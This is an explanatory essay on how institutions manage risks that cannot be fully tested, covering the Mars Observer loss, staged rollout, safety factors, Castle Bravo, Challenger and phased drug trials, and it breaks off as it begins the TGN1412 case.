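# Pilots, staged rollout and safety margins for risks that cannot be tested in full

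## Why some risks cannot be fully tested, and what institutions do instead

Engineers, doctors, governments and software companies often have to make decisions before they can find out everything that might go wrong. A new drug may have a side effect too rare for any trial to show, and a new school policy may work in ten schools but fail in ten thousand. An untestable risk is a possible harm that no test before the decision can rule out under the conditions that will matter. Institutions usually go ahead despite such risks, but they build in spare strength, expose a few people before many, try a measure in one place first, and keep a way to reverse the decision. Companies that release AI models now take similar precautions.

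NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer spacecraft in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The loss shows how competent people can miss a risk they cannot test.

### The loss of the Mars Observer

NASA launched the spacecraft on 25 September 1992, and it flew for eleven months with only minor trouble. On 21 August 1993 it began to pressurise its propellant tanks for the engine burn that would put it into orbit. The project team had programmed the transmitter to switch off beforehand because they worried that the shock from the small explosive charges that open the valves might damage it. They expected about fourteen minutes of silence, but the signal never returned.

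The inquiry therefore had neither wreckage nor data. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) considered some sixty ways the spacecraft could have failed and ruled out those that did not fit the loss of contact. It judged one explanation "most probable" but said it could not prove it. The main engines used a fuel, monomethyl hydrazine, and an oxidiser, nitrogen tetroxide, which ignite on contact. One helium supply pressurised both tanks through shared tubing, with one-way valves between the oxidiser and that tubing. The Board believed that during the long, cold flight a gram or two of oxidiser leaked through the valves and condensed in the coldest stretch of pipe. Helium rushing in would then have pushed it into the fuel line, where the two liquids would have burned and burst the titanium tube. Escaping gas would have set the spacecraft spinning while fuel sprayed over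 its wiring.

Three other explanations remained possible: a stuck pressure regulator, an explosive charge that shot out of its valve, and a short circuit. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, held its own review, and its *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* also lists oxidiser seeping past a valve as one way a line could have burst.

The first plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, managers decided in February 1992 to wait until the spacecraft neared Mars, because other spacecraft had run into problems after early pressurisation. The Board explains that they were worried traces of the two propellants could react and form salts that could foul the regulator. This sensible precaution against a known fault meant that the valves had eleven months to leak instead of five days.

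A ground test could have caught part of this. After the loss, JPL engineers tested valves identical to those on board and found what the Board called "a rather surprising amount" of leakage. Extrapolated to the whole cruise, the leakage came to one or two grams even with every valve working properly. Before launch, the project had accepted the valves because of their record in Earth orbit, where they never had to stay sealed for months.

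The rest is much harder to reproduce. The leak measurements cover at most about 300 hours, while the flight lasted about 8,000. Air Force engineers then mixed the two propellants twelve times in plumbing similar to the spacecraft's. Ten runs produced no significant pressure pulse, and one gave an unconfirmed reading. The remaining run bulged a steel tube, which implied a pressure of at least 11,000 pounds per square inch (psi), roughly enough to burst the spacecraft's titanium tubing at room temperature. All twelve runs took place under gravity, and the Board thought that weightlessness probably made a significant difference. An engineer who tried the experiment a few times before launch could easily have seen no sign of a problem.

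The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses the same case to argue that no centrifuge or vacuum chamber on Earth would have matched eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. It says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, whereas the Board placed it at the pressurisation of the tanks, 68 hours before the engine was due to fire. The argument about conditions holds despite this error. But the essay makes the loss look less preventable than it was, since the leak on its own showed up in laboratory bench tests once someone looked for it.

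### Three obstacles to testing

A one-shot decision is one whose failure removes the chance to try again. *Irretrievability* gives the example of the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began to build in 1929. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed before the French could respond, and France had no second campaign in which to use what it had learned. *Irretrievability* argues that a project can allow many errors in its parts and still allow none as a whole, just as a shoe company can redesign a shoe several times but go bankrupt only once. The essay therefore treats it as a fallacy of composition to argue that a war is not one-shot because it consists of many engagements, most of which an army can survive losing.

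Whether a decision is one-shot also depends on who is deciding. The Mars Observer was a single chance for the scientists who had staked part of their careers on it, while humanity could still build another probe. (The essay's real concern is advanced AI, where writers dispute whether there will be a "first critical try" that nobody survives failing.)

In other cases a second try is possible, but nobody can reproduce the real conditions in advance. This is true of eleven months in zero gravity and, more commonly, of human behaviour. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that drivers with better brakes have tended to drive faster or brake later. Engineers can measure on a test track how quickly the new brakes stop a car, but they can learn much less there about how people will drive once they trust the brakes, because that trust comes from ordinary use.

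The remaining obstacle is harm that is too rare or too slow to appear in a test. Hansson illustrates rare harm with the strength of materials. Engineers can break enough samples to learn how strong a typical piece is, but two different probability curves often fit the data equally well, and they may differ widely for the weakest pieces, which are the ones that matter for a collapse. For slow harm, he describes the Swedish plan to bury nuclear waste deep in rock, in copper canisters packed in clay. No trial can run as long as the canisters must last. The planners have relied on successive barriers, so that if the copper fails for an unforeseen reason, the clay and the rock may still hold.

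Hansson uses a distinction from decision theory. Decision-makers face *risk*, in the technical sense, when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in roulette. They face *uncertainty* when they do not know the probabilities, and they may not even know what the possible outcomes are. Most untestable risks fall under uncertainty. Hansson remarks that it is hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the chance that it is wrong.

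### Four practices

Institutions have four main ways of acting under these limits. The oldest is the *margin*, a reserve against error, such as a beam stronger than its load requires or more distance between aircraft than they should ever need.

*Exposure* is the number of people, machines or places a possible fault can reach at a given stage. A *phased trial* increases exposure in planned steps, and each step begins only if the previous one gave good results. New medicines are tested this way. The steps can also take place within a single machine. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board thought that pressurising more gradually, with the transmitter on and a check at each step, might well have let controllers detect and correct a potentially catastrophic failure.

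In a *pilot*, an institution applies a measure to a small population to decide whether to apply it to everyone. Governments use pilots for welfare rules and school programmes, usually to find out both whether the measure works and whether it does harm.

Institutions that use *reversible deployment* expect some faults to get through and keep the means to undo them. Software companies, for example, release an update to a growing share of users and keep the old version ready. This works only if the fault does not disable the means of undoing it. In 1982, a software update to the Viking 1 lander cut the radio link that any repair would have needed.

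The value of a trial or pilot also depends on its detection rate and its transfer. The *detection rate* is the chance that a small stage reveals an existing fault, which depends on the size of the stage and how common the harm is. If a fault hurts one user in 10,000, a stage with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of producing even one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 users, and someone must still notice the case and trace it to its cause. *Transfer* is the degree to which small-scale findings hold at full scale. A fault that appears only when everybody uses a system at once will never appear in a small stage.

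### A simple model

The numbers in the following model are illustrative and do not describe an actual case. Suppose that a fault exists with probability *p* and would cause a loss *L* at full scale. A first stage reaches a fraction *f* of the whole and, if the fault exists, reveals it with probability *d*. If it reveals nothing, the release goes ahead everywhere. Undoing a full release prevents a share *r* of the remaining loss.

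When the fault exists, the first stage costs *fL* whatever happens next. With probability *d* the institution sees the fault and stops there. With probability 1 − *d* it goes on to expose the remaining fraction, 1 − *f*, and then recovers the share *r* of what it loses. The expected loss is therefore

*pL*[*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)]

Without a first stage or any way of undoing the release, the expected loss would be *pL*. The expression in square brackets is the share of that loss that remains with the precautions in place. With *f* = 1%, *d* = 80% and *r* = 0, it is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, or 20.8%. If the institution can undo half the remaining damage, so that *r* = 50%, the share falls to 10.9%. The table splits each total by whether the first stage caught the fault, and adds three variations.

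| First stage (*f*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Share saved by undoing (*r*) | Loss from faults caught | Loss from faults missed | Share of original loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0 | 0.8% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| 1% | 80% | 50% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 0 | 0.9% | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50.5% | 50.5% |

Nearly all the remaining loss comes from faults that the first stage missed. Making the first stage ten times smaller, from 1% to 0.1%, therefore barely reduces the loss. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% nearly halves it, and so does being able to undo half the damage. A pilot that cannot detect the fault gives no protection, and in the last row the entire reduction in loss comes from undoing damage.

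Each practice affects a different part of the formula. Margins lower *p* because a structure with spare strength will survive some errors that would otherwise become faults. Trials and pilots affect *f* and *d*, and reversibility affects *r*. Poor transfer lowers *d*, which is easy to overlook because a pilot that finds nothing looks the same whether the measure is safe or the fault only appears at scale.

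The model makes staged rollout look safer than it is in at least two ways. It treats *f* and *d* as independent, although a smaller first stage usually has a lower detection rate, as the example of the 10,000 users showed. An institution that shrinks its first stage to protect people may therefore expose more of them later. The model also assumes that a fault in the first stage causes only that stage's share of the loss, but a fault that spreads, as an infection does, can cause the full *L* from a single site.

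Hansson's point about uncertainty applies to *p*, which for an untestable risk is often little better than a guess. Because *p* stands outside the brackets, it does not affect the share of the expected loss that a first stage removes. A stage that removes four fifths of the loss does so whether the chance of a fault is one in ten or one in a thousand. But *d* and *r* are often guesses as well, and an institution that has never seen a certain kind of fault has little basis for estimating how likely it is to catch one.

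There was only one Mars Observer spacecraft, so *f* was 1. The expression in brackets then also equals 1, whatever the values of *d* and *r*, so only *p* was left to work on. The designers allowed a margin by rating the propellant tanks to burst at one and a half times the highest pressure they expected. But the Board ordered simulations, which it regarded as an upper bound, and these gave peaks of 30,000 psi or more in a line that should have carried about 260 psi. No ordinary safety margin covers a hundredfold error. The Board recommended keeping the fuel and the oxidiser properly apart.

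## Safety factors and margins in engineering

The Board recommended that designers remove the danger by keeping the Mars Observer's fuel and oxidiser apart. A stronger pipe would have left the danger in place but given the spacecraft a better chance of surviving it. Hansson describes four principles of safe design that engineers use in many fields, and he puts removing the danger, or *inherently safe design*, first. For example, a builder who follows this principle chooses fireproof materials over flammable ones that someone has to keep cool.

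For the dangers that remain, engineers use *safety factors*, which make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. They also use *negative feedback*, in which a device shuts itself down when something goes wrong. For example, a train stops if the driver falls asleep and lets go of a handle. Finally, they set up *multiple independent barriers*, such as the copper, clay and rock in the Swedish plan for nuclear waste. Only the safety factor is a single number, which makes it easy to apply but also to misread.

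### Ratios and differences

A *safety factor* is the ratio of the load a structure can carry to the most its designers expect it to carry. A *safety margin* is the difference between the two. A bridge that can carry 150 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 100 has a safety factor of 1.5 and a safety margin of 50 tonnes. Structural engineers mostly use factors. The spacing between aircraft is an example of a margin.

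Hansson traces the use of "factor" in this sense to an engineering manual of 1858. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. A structure may need a separate factor for each way it could fail, such as one for permanent bending and another for fatigue, the slow weakening caused by repeated loading.

Hansson (2010), in *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits*, defines the numerator of a safety factor as the greatest burden "not believed to cause damage". The word "believed" matters because engineers seldom know how strong a finished structure is. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, points out that most structures never collapse, so nobody learns how much reserve strength they had. Traditional building codes were therefore based on experience of which practices had produced safe buildings, without an analysis of every uncertainty behind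 them.

In Britain in the early 1970s, structural failures killed only about 14 people a year, half of them during construction, according to Thoft-Christensen's figures. Per hour of exposure, car travel was about 28,000 times as deadly. But this good record comes from familiar kinds of structure. It is much weaker evidence that a new kind is safe, because nobody has yet learned from its failures.

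### What a factor covers

Hansson lists five sources of failure that standard accounts of structural mechanics expect a safety factor to cover:

1. loads higher than the designers foresaw
2. materials worse than they foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in the design

Statistics can describe how loads and materials vary, at least near the average. Errors of theory are harder to measure. Thoft-Christensen measures them by dividing a structure's actual strength by the strength the model predicted, and treating the ratio as varying from case to case. This works for a type of beam that engineers have broken many times, but not for a way of failing that nobody has seen or a design mistake that nobody has noticed.

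Designing for the worst case instead of using statistics can be wasteful, as Thoft-Christensen shows with the example of a column that supports six floors. Suppose the load on each floor changes at random every hour, independently of the others, and is at its maximum 1% of the time. The chance that all six floors reach their maximum together at least once in fifty years is then about one in a million. A column strong enough for that moment would cost a great deal, and its full strength would almost never be used. He adds that the result depends on the floors being independent. If one event fills the whole building, the loads rise together.

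### Partial factors

Many engineers now split the safety factor into parts. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a simplified version of the rule. The designer multiplies the load *S* by one factor, *a*, and divides the strength *R* by another, *b*. The design passes if

*S* × *a* ≤ *R* / *b*

Both factors are at least 1. *S* and *R* are usually cautious values instead of averages, chosen so that the actual load stays below *S* 95% of the time and 95% of pieces are stronger than *R*. For example, if *S* is 100 and *a* is 1.5, the design must allow for a load of 150. If *R* is 200 and *b* is 1.2, the designer may count on a strength of about 167, which exceeds 150, so the design passes.

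With separate factors, engineers can add more margin where there is more uncertainty. They can use a smaller *b* for a material of very consistent quality and a larger *a* for a load that is hard to predict. Clausen and Cantwell note that the factors may also include an allowance for errors in measurement or theory, and another for the number of people who will be in or near the structure.

### From animal doses to human doses

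Toxicologists face a similar problem because they cannot ethically test harmful doses of a chemical on people. They take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by a series of *uncertainty factors* to get the *reference dose*, which they regard as unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. Clausen and Cantwell give the usual values for these factors, taken from work published in 1996.

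| Gap in the evidence | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| From animals to people | 10 |
| From people in general to sensitive groups, such as pregnant women | 10, sometimes as low as 1 |
| From a short study to long exposure | Below 10 |
| Missing studies of other possible harms | 1 to 100 |
| Anything else, by expert judgement | Below 10 |

Suppose that rats show no harm from 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in a study of 90 days. With factors of 10 for the change of species, 10 for sensitive people and 5 for the short study, toxicologists divide by 500. The reference dose is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. (Drug developers apply a similar margin when they choose the first dose to give to people.)

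The factor for the change of species is a numerical guess about how results in rats transfer to people. The usual factor of 10 protects people if they are up to ten times as sensitive as rats. The difference could be larger, and Clausen and Cantwell observe that better information could justify a factor above 10 if it showed that a chemical had effects to which people are much more sensitive.

The method also assumes that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause a given harm than a larger one, and that a lower dose can make up for a study too short to detect slow harm. A 90-day study may miss a disease that takes years to appear, and dividing the dose by 5 helps only if the disease depends on the dose in roughly the way toxicologists expect.

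### How one factor can hide different risks

Suppose a structure's strength averages 150 and its load averages 100, giving a safety factor of 1.5 based on the averages. The standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) is 15 for strength and 20 for load. Both follow the bell-shaped normal curve and vary independently.

The structure fails when load exceeds strength, making strength minus load negative. That difference has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25. The *reliability index* is the number of standard deviations between the average difference and zero, here 50/25 = 2. If the difference follows the normal curve, it falls two or more standard deviations below its average about 2.3% of the time, which is the failure probability.

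Now suppose the engineers have misjudged how much the load varies, and its true standard deviation is 40. The standard deviation of the difference rises to 42.7, the reliability index drops to 1.17, and the failure probability is about 12%. The safety factor is still 1.5 and the margin is still 50. The table adds two more cases.

| Average strength | Deviation of strength | Deviation of load | Safety factor | Reliability index | Failure probability |
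|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 20 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 150 | 15 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 12% |
| 150 | 5 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.47 | 4 in a million |
| 185 | 15 | 40 | 1.85 | 1.99 | 2.3% |

A safety factor of 1.5 can therefore mean a failure probability of 12% or of 4 in a million. With the more variable load, the factor must be 1.85 to bring the failure probability back to 2.3%.

The failure probability also depends on the assumed shape of the curve for strength and load. With the same averages and deviations, switching to a lognormal curve, which is lopsided and has a longer upper tail, raises the probability in the first row only from 2.3% to 2.9%, but raises the one in the third row from about 4 in a million to about 49 in a million. Engineers can seldom tell from test data which curve is right, so the very small probabilities that matter for safe structures are also the least reliable.

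Partial factors deal with some of this. In the first row, 95% of pieces are stronger than about 125, and 95% of actual loads fall below about 133, so the design fails the check even without factors. In the third row the two values are 142 and 116, which leaves room for factors of 1.1 on each side. But the check depends on the engineers' estimate of the load's standard deviation. If they think it is 20 when it is 40, they will use a load of 133 when they should use 166.

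### Should probabilities replace factors?

Results like these have led some engineers to argue for designing directly to a target probability of failure. The FESI Bulletin (2018) dates the first statistical treatments of the safety factor to the 1940s and the main theory of probabilistic design to the 1960s. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that because strength and load both vary, their ratio varies too, so no single value of it means much to an engineer. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety.

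The practical complaint about fixed safety factors is that they spread safety unevenly and cost too much. Two buildings can meet the same code while one is much more likely to fail, and the owner of the safer one may have paid for strength that does little good. Thoft-Christensen suggests that another million spent on stronger structures might save few lives compared with the same sum spent on road safety or health care. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* describes other problems. The choice of factors can shift business from one building material to another, or shut a material out of the market. It can also prevent engineers from showing that an existing building meets the rules, even if the building has stood for centuries.

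Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue for keeping both. They think probabilistic analysis is especially useful for deciding which dangers to tackle first and judging how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. They regard safety factors as indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

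Hansson illustrates the point with the *Titanic*, whose builders thought it unsinkable and gave it lifeboats for only about half the people on board. He then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for a ship that really is unsinkable. According to a risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and the money could save many more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still insist on the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong, and the result would be disastrous if it were.

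Suppose, for illustration, that the analysts put the chance of sinking at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that they have overlooked something serious, in which case the ship has a one in ten chance of sinking. The overall chance is then about one in ten thousand, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. This is a hundred times the analysts' figure, so the cost per life saved falls from 1,000 million dollars to 10 million. But the result depends almost entirely on the one in a thousand, which cannot be estimated from data, so an engineer could justify any precaution by making that number large enough.

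Both methods require someone to decide how much safety is enough. Clausen and Cantwell compare safety factors to the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule reflects knowledge about brakes and reaction times, but also a judgement that two seconds is too dangerous and four is more than drivers need. A safety factor of 1.5 reflects a similar judgement, which people who use the code may never see. Designing to a probability makes the judgement visible, because someone has to write down the failure rate they will accept. The 1969 paper *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* proposed combining the two methods, with an allowable risk for what engineers can calculate and an uncertainty factor for what they cannot.

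Doorn and Hansson are more convincing about unknown dangers, but the lifeboat example overstates how much safety factors protect. Lifeboats help whatever makes the ship sink, whereas extra strength in a beam helps only if the load is too great or the beam too weak. A margin protects only against variation in the quantity in which engineers measured it. People can lose sight of this, as they did with a hydrogen bomb test and a space shuttle.

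### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States carried out the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

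The usual explanation is that the designers did not allow for the tritium that fast neutrons make from lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that feeds the fusion reaction. The other form, lithium-6, readily absorbs neutrons and also produces it. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise attributes the miscalculation to the lithium fuel, which added far more to the yield than scientists had expected.

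Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the lithium-7 explanation false. Both work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. They agree that scientists knew little about the reaction at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the reaction's likelihood at about a seventh of the modern value, though it measured only one of the ways the reaction can happen. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results using its own codes.

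Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they say the real reason may never be known. Their paper gives no figure for the lithium-7 contribution, so outsiders have to rely on the agreement between the two laboratories. That is still better evidence than there is for the usual story. It also makes the case more awkward for designers, because they could add a missing reaction to a checklist but don't know what to check for when the error in the theory is unidentified.

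A large safety factor on the yield would have covered the error whatever its cause. Fifteen megatons is two and a half times the lower forecast, far smaller than the hundredfold error in the Mars Observer's fuel line. But the fallout also depended on factors other than the yield.

According to *Castle Bravo* (2013), an official American history of the test, the planners believed they could carry out the Castle tests safely without evacuating the nearby atolls. This was partly because they had found puzzlingly little radioactive contamination after exploding an earlier device, Mike, with a yield of 10.4 megatons, in November 1952. The debris had apparently risen into the upper atmosphere and dispersed. Budget cuts also encouraged them to avoid an evacuation.

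Forecasters predicted that the winds on the day would carry the heaviest fallout no closer than 45 miles to any inhabited place, and aircraft later found the worst contamination about where they had predicted. But debris fell from the upper atmosphere sooner than anyone had expected, which the history treats as the key to the contamination. The 45-mile margin gave much less protection against an error in how fast the fallout would fall than against an error in its path. Extra allowance for a bigger explosion would not have fixed the error in timing either. Mike, which was in effect an earlier stage of the same trial, had wrongly made the planners more confident.

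### The Challenger's "safety factor of three"

In January 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, examined NASA's reasoning in an appendix to its report.

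On one earlier shuttle flight, gas had eroded one of the booster's seal rings to a depth of a third of its radius. Engineers had found in an experiment that a ring did not fail until it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, objected that this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing, because its designers intended the beam not to crack. The booster's designers likewise had not intended the seals to erode, so any erosion showed that they did not understand what was happening.

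NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion, but engineers had built it by fitting a curve to data from a similar material. Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted and others were half. A flight with a predicted erosion of a third of the radius could therefore easily have produced two thirds, which would have cut the supposed safety factor of three to 1.5 even without the other uncertainties. Feynman added that hot gas sometimes blew past a ring that had eroded only slightly or not at all. A safety factor calculated from the depth of erosion offered no protection against that kind of failure.

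He found that NASA had also weakened a genuine safety factor in the shuttle's main engines, step by step. The original rule, which followed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) practice, was that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the running time to be certified. NASA later applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running. Inspectors had found the earliest cracks after that same running time, so the limit no longer included the factor of two. Engineers found cracks in about two thirds of the blade sets they tested for longer than this, and in some later tests after only 1,150 seconds.

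Finally, officials stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a broken blade. They reasoned that cracks grow slowly, so inspectors could replace a cracked blade between flights. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and no broken ones, and Feynman accepted that the officials might be right. But he objected that nobody knew whether cracks always grow that slowly. The engines worked perfectly on the *Challenger*'s last flight, so the accident is not evidence for or against his concern about them.

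The shuttle is also relevant to the dispute over probabilities. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. As Doorn and Hansson would expect, it is hard to see how a probability could have replaced the safety factor when estimates inside one organisation differed a thousandfold. Yet Feynman wanted NASA to pay more attention to statistics. The official responsible for range safety had counted past rocket flights and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. This rough count was a better guide than the factor of three. NASA officials had set it aside because it came from uncrewed rockets, and they maintained that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close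 to 1.0".

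## Phased clinical trials

Drug developers set their safety factor in advance, whereas NASA officials worked out the shuttle's "safety factor of three" after the seals had begun to erode. Developers give the first volunteers much less of a drug than animals have tolerated, then check the safety factor by exposing people in stages, from a few dozen volunteers up to everyone who takes the drug once it is on sale.

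### The sequence of phases

Researchers first test a new drug on cells and animals to learn which doses do harm. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* (Karakunnel, Bui and colleagues, 2018) describes the four phases of human study that follow. The table's trial sizes for phases 2 and 3 come from American regulations.

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Who can stop it |
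|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory studies | Which doses do harm, and what kind? | None | The developer, or a regulator who refuses permission for human trials |
| Phase 1 | How much can people tolerate, and how does the body absorb and remove the drug? | 20 to 80, usually healthy | The trial's doctors, the sponsor or the regulator |
| Phase 2 | Does the drug work in patients? | Up to several hundred | The same |
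| Phase 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Several hundred to several thousand | The same, often on the advice of an independent committee that sees the results as they come in |
| Phase 4, after approval | What happens in ordinary use? | Thousands to millions | The manufacturer or the regulator, by withdrawing the drug |

About 70% of experimental drugs in the United States pass phase 1. The healthy volunteers who take part gain no medical benefit, so regulators expect the risk to them to be very small.

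In Britain, an ethics committee must approve a drug trial before it begins. But the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes legal advice from March 2006 that a committee could not withdraw its approval afterwards. If its members became worried, they could only write to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

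### Setting the first human dose

In July 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its method for choosing a first dose. As with chemicals, toxicologists begin with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals (the *no observed adverse effect level*). They convert it to a human equivalent, usually in proportion to body surface area, because small animals tend to clear drugs faster for their weight. If they have results from several species, they normally use the lowest human equivalent. They then divide by a safety factor of at least 10, and may reduce the result further if the drug would already be active at that dose. The method covers only the starting dose, not how far or how fast to raise it, according to an FDA presentation.

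The conversion from animals to people can go badly wrong. *Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an invented drug with clearance (the rate at which the body removes it) measured in four species. A line through the points fits closely and predicts a human clearance of 110 millilitres a minute, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 6 to 1,970. If the true figure were 6, a given dose would produce about 18 times the expected exposure, which is more than a tenfold safety factor covers.

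In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims asks why developers should start with the highest dose they think is safe when they could start with the lowest dose they think is active. The *minimum anticipated biological effect level* is the smallest dose developers expect to have any effect in people. They estimate it from all the available evidence, including how strongly the drug binds to its target and how human cells respond to it in the laboratory.

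Sims compares the two methods using TGN1412, an antibody that nearly killed six volunteers in 2006. It activates T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface.

| Step in the calculation | Dose (mg per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|
| Highest dose without observed harm in monkeys | 50 |
| Human equivalent by body surface area | 16 |
| After the usual safety factor of 10 | 1.6 |
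| After the factor of 160 that the developers used | 0.1 |
| Lowest active dose, from human cells in the laboratory | about 0.003 |
| Lowest active dose, from binding to the receptor | about 0.001 |

The cell estimate comes from a 2003 study of the mouse antibody from which the developers made TGN1412. Human T cells began to multiply at a concentration of 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. A 70-kilogram adult has about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, so a dose of 0.25 milligrams, or a little over 0.003 mg/kg, would produce that concentration.

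For the binding estimate, Sims calculated that a dose of 0.1 mg/kg would occupy about 90% of CD28 receptors. That may be acceptable for a drug that blocks its receptor, but TGN1412 activates CD28. For drugs that activate their receptor, Sims suggests a starting dose that occupies less than 10% of receptors. For TGN1412 that is about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the volunteers received.

The developers had been cautious by the standards of the first method, using a safety factor 16 times larger than the usual minimum, but the number they divided by that factor was a poor guide to the drug's effects in people.

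Sims made these calculations after the accident, when it was clear which evidence mattered. Nobody knew how the mouse antibody's potency compared with TGN1412's, and the 10% limit is a judgement. Sims warns that there is "no simple algorithm" for the lowest active dose. Developers who start lower need more steps to reach a useful dose, so their trials take longer.

European guidance has moved towards Sims's view. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* (Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues, 2018) describes the revised guideline of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which took effect in February 2018. Under the guideline, healthy volunteers should start below the dose at which the drug becomes active, unless the developer can make a strong case for a higher dose. The no-harm level in animals is still used, but mainly to guide the maximum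 exposure the trial may reach.

### Raising the dose

A safe first dose postpones the problem, because developers must eventually give enough of the drug to have an effect. Sims points out that the effects of some drugs increase gradually with the dose, while those of others appear abruptly as the dose rises. With the second type, a threefold increase could take volunteers from no effect to a dangerous one. Sims suggests dividing a dose over several days, for example 10% on the first day, 30% on the second and 60% on the third. This would have only partly protected the volunteers given TGN1412. By Sims's figures, a tenth of the dose would still have occupied more than 40% of the receptors, although doctors could have withheld the rest.

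Cancer researchers traditionally use the *3+3 rule* to decide when to stop raising a dose. They give a dose to three patients. If none suffers serious harm, the next three patients receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three suffers serious harm. If two or more patients at one dose suffer serious harm, the researchers return to the next lower dose.

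Suppose a dose would seriously harm one patient in three. The chance that none of the first three patients is harmed is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The chance that exactly one is harmed is about 44%, and the next three are then all unharmed about 30% of the time, which adds another 13 percentage points. The researchers will therefore raise this dose about 43% of the time. The table gives the result for other rates of harm.

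| Share of patients the dose would seriously harm | Chance that the first three all escape | Chance that researchers go higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 91% |
| 20% | 51% | 71% |
| 33% | 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 13% | 17% |
| 67% | 4% | 5% |

Researchers often discover the mistake at the next dose. If that dose would harm half of those who take it, the researchers have only a 17% chance of raising the dose again, so the chance of raising it both times is about 7%. But they discover the mistake by harming patients who receive the higher dose. People with advanced cancer may accept that risk in the hope of treatment, though it would be much harder to justify for healthy volunteers.

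Larger groups give more reassurance, but even they cannot rule out a rare harm. If nobody in a group of *n* people suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*. A harm with rate *p* affects none of the *n* people with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The bound is therefore about 1 in 27 after 80 unharmed volunteers, and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 unharmed patients. Karakunnel and colleagues cite a review of Pfizer's phase 1 units, where none of 11,028 volunteers who took a trial drug between 2004 and 2011 died or had a life-threatening complication. The upper bound is then about 1 in 3,700, but it is an average over the kinds of drug that Pfizer was testing, so it is little guide to the risk of a drug that works in a new way.

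### TGN1412

TeGenero, a German company, developed TGN1412 for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It expected the drug to multiply regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system. The contract research company Parexel first gave the drug to people on 13 March 2006, in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy men received the drug and two received salt water.

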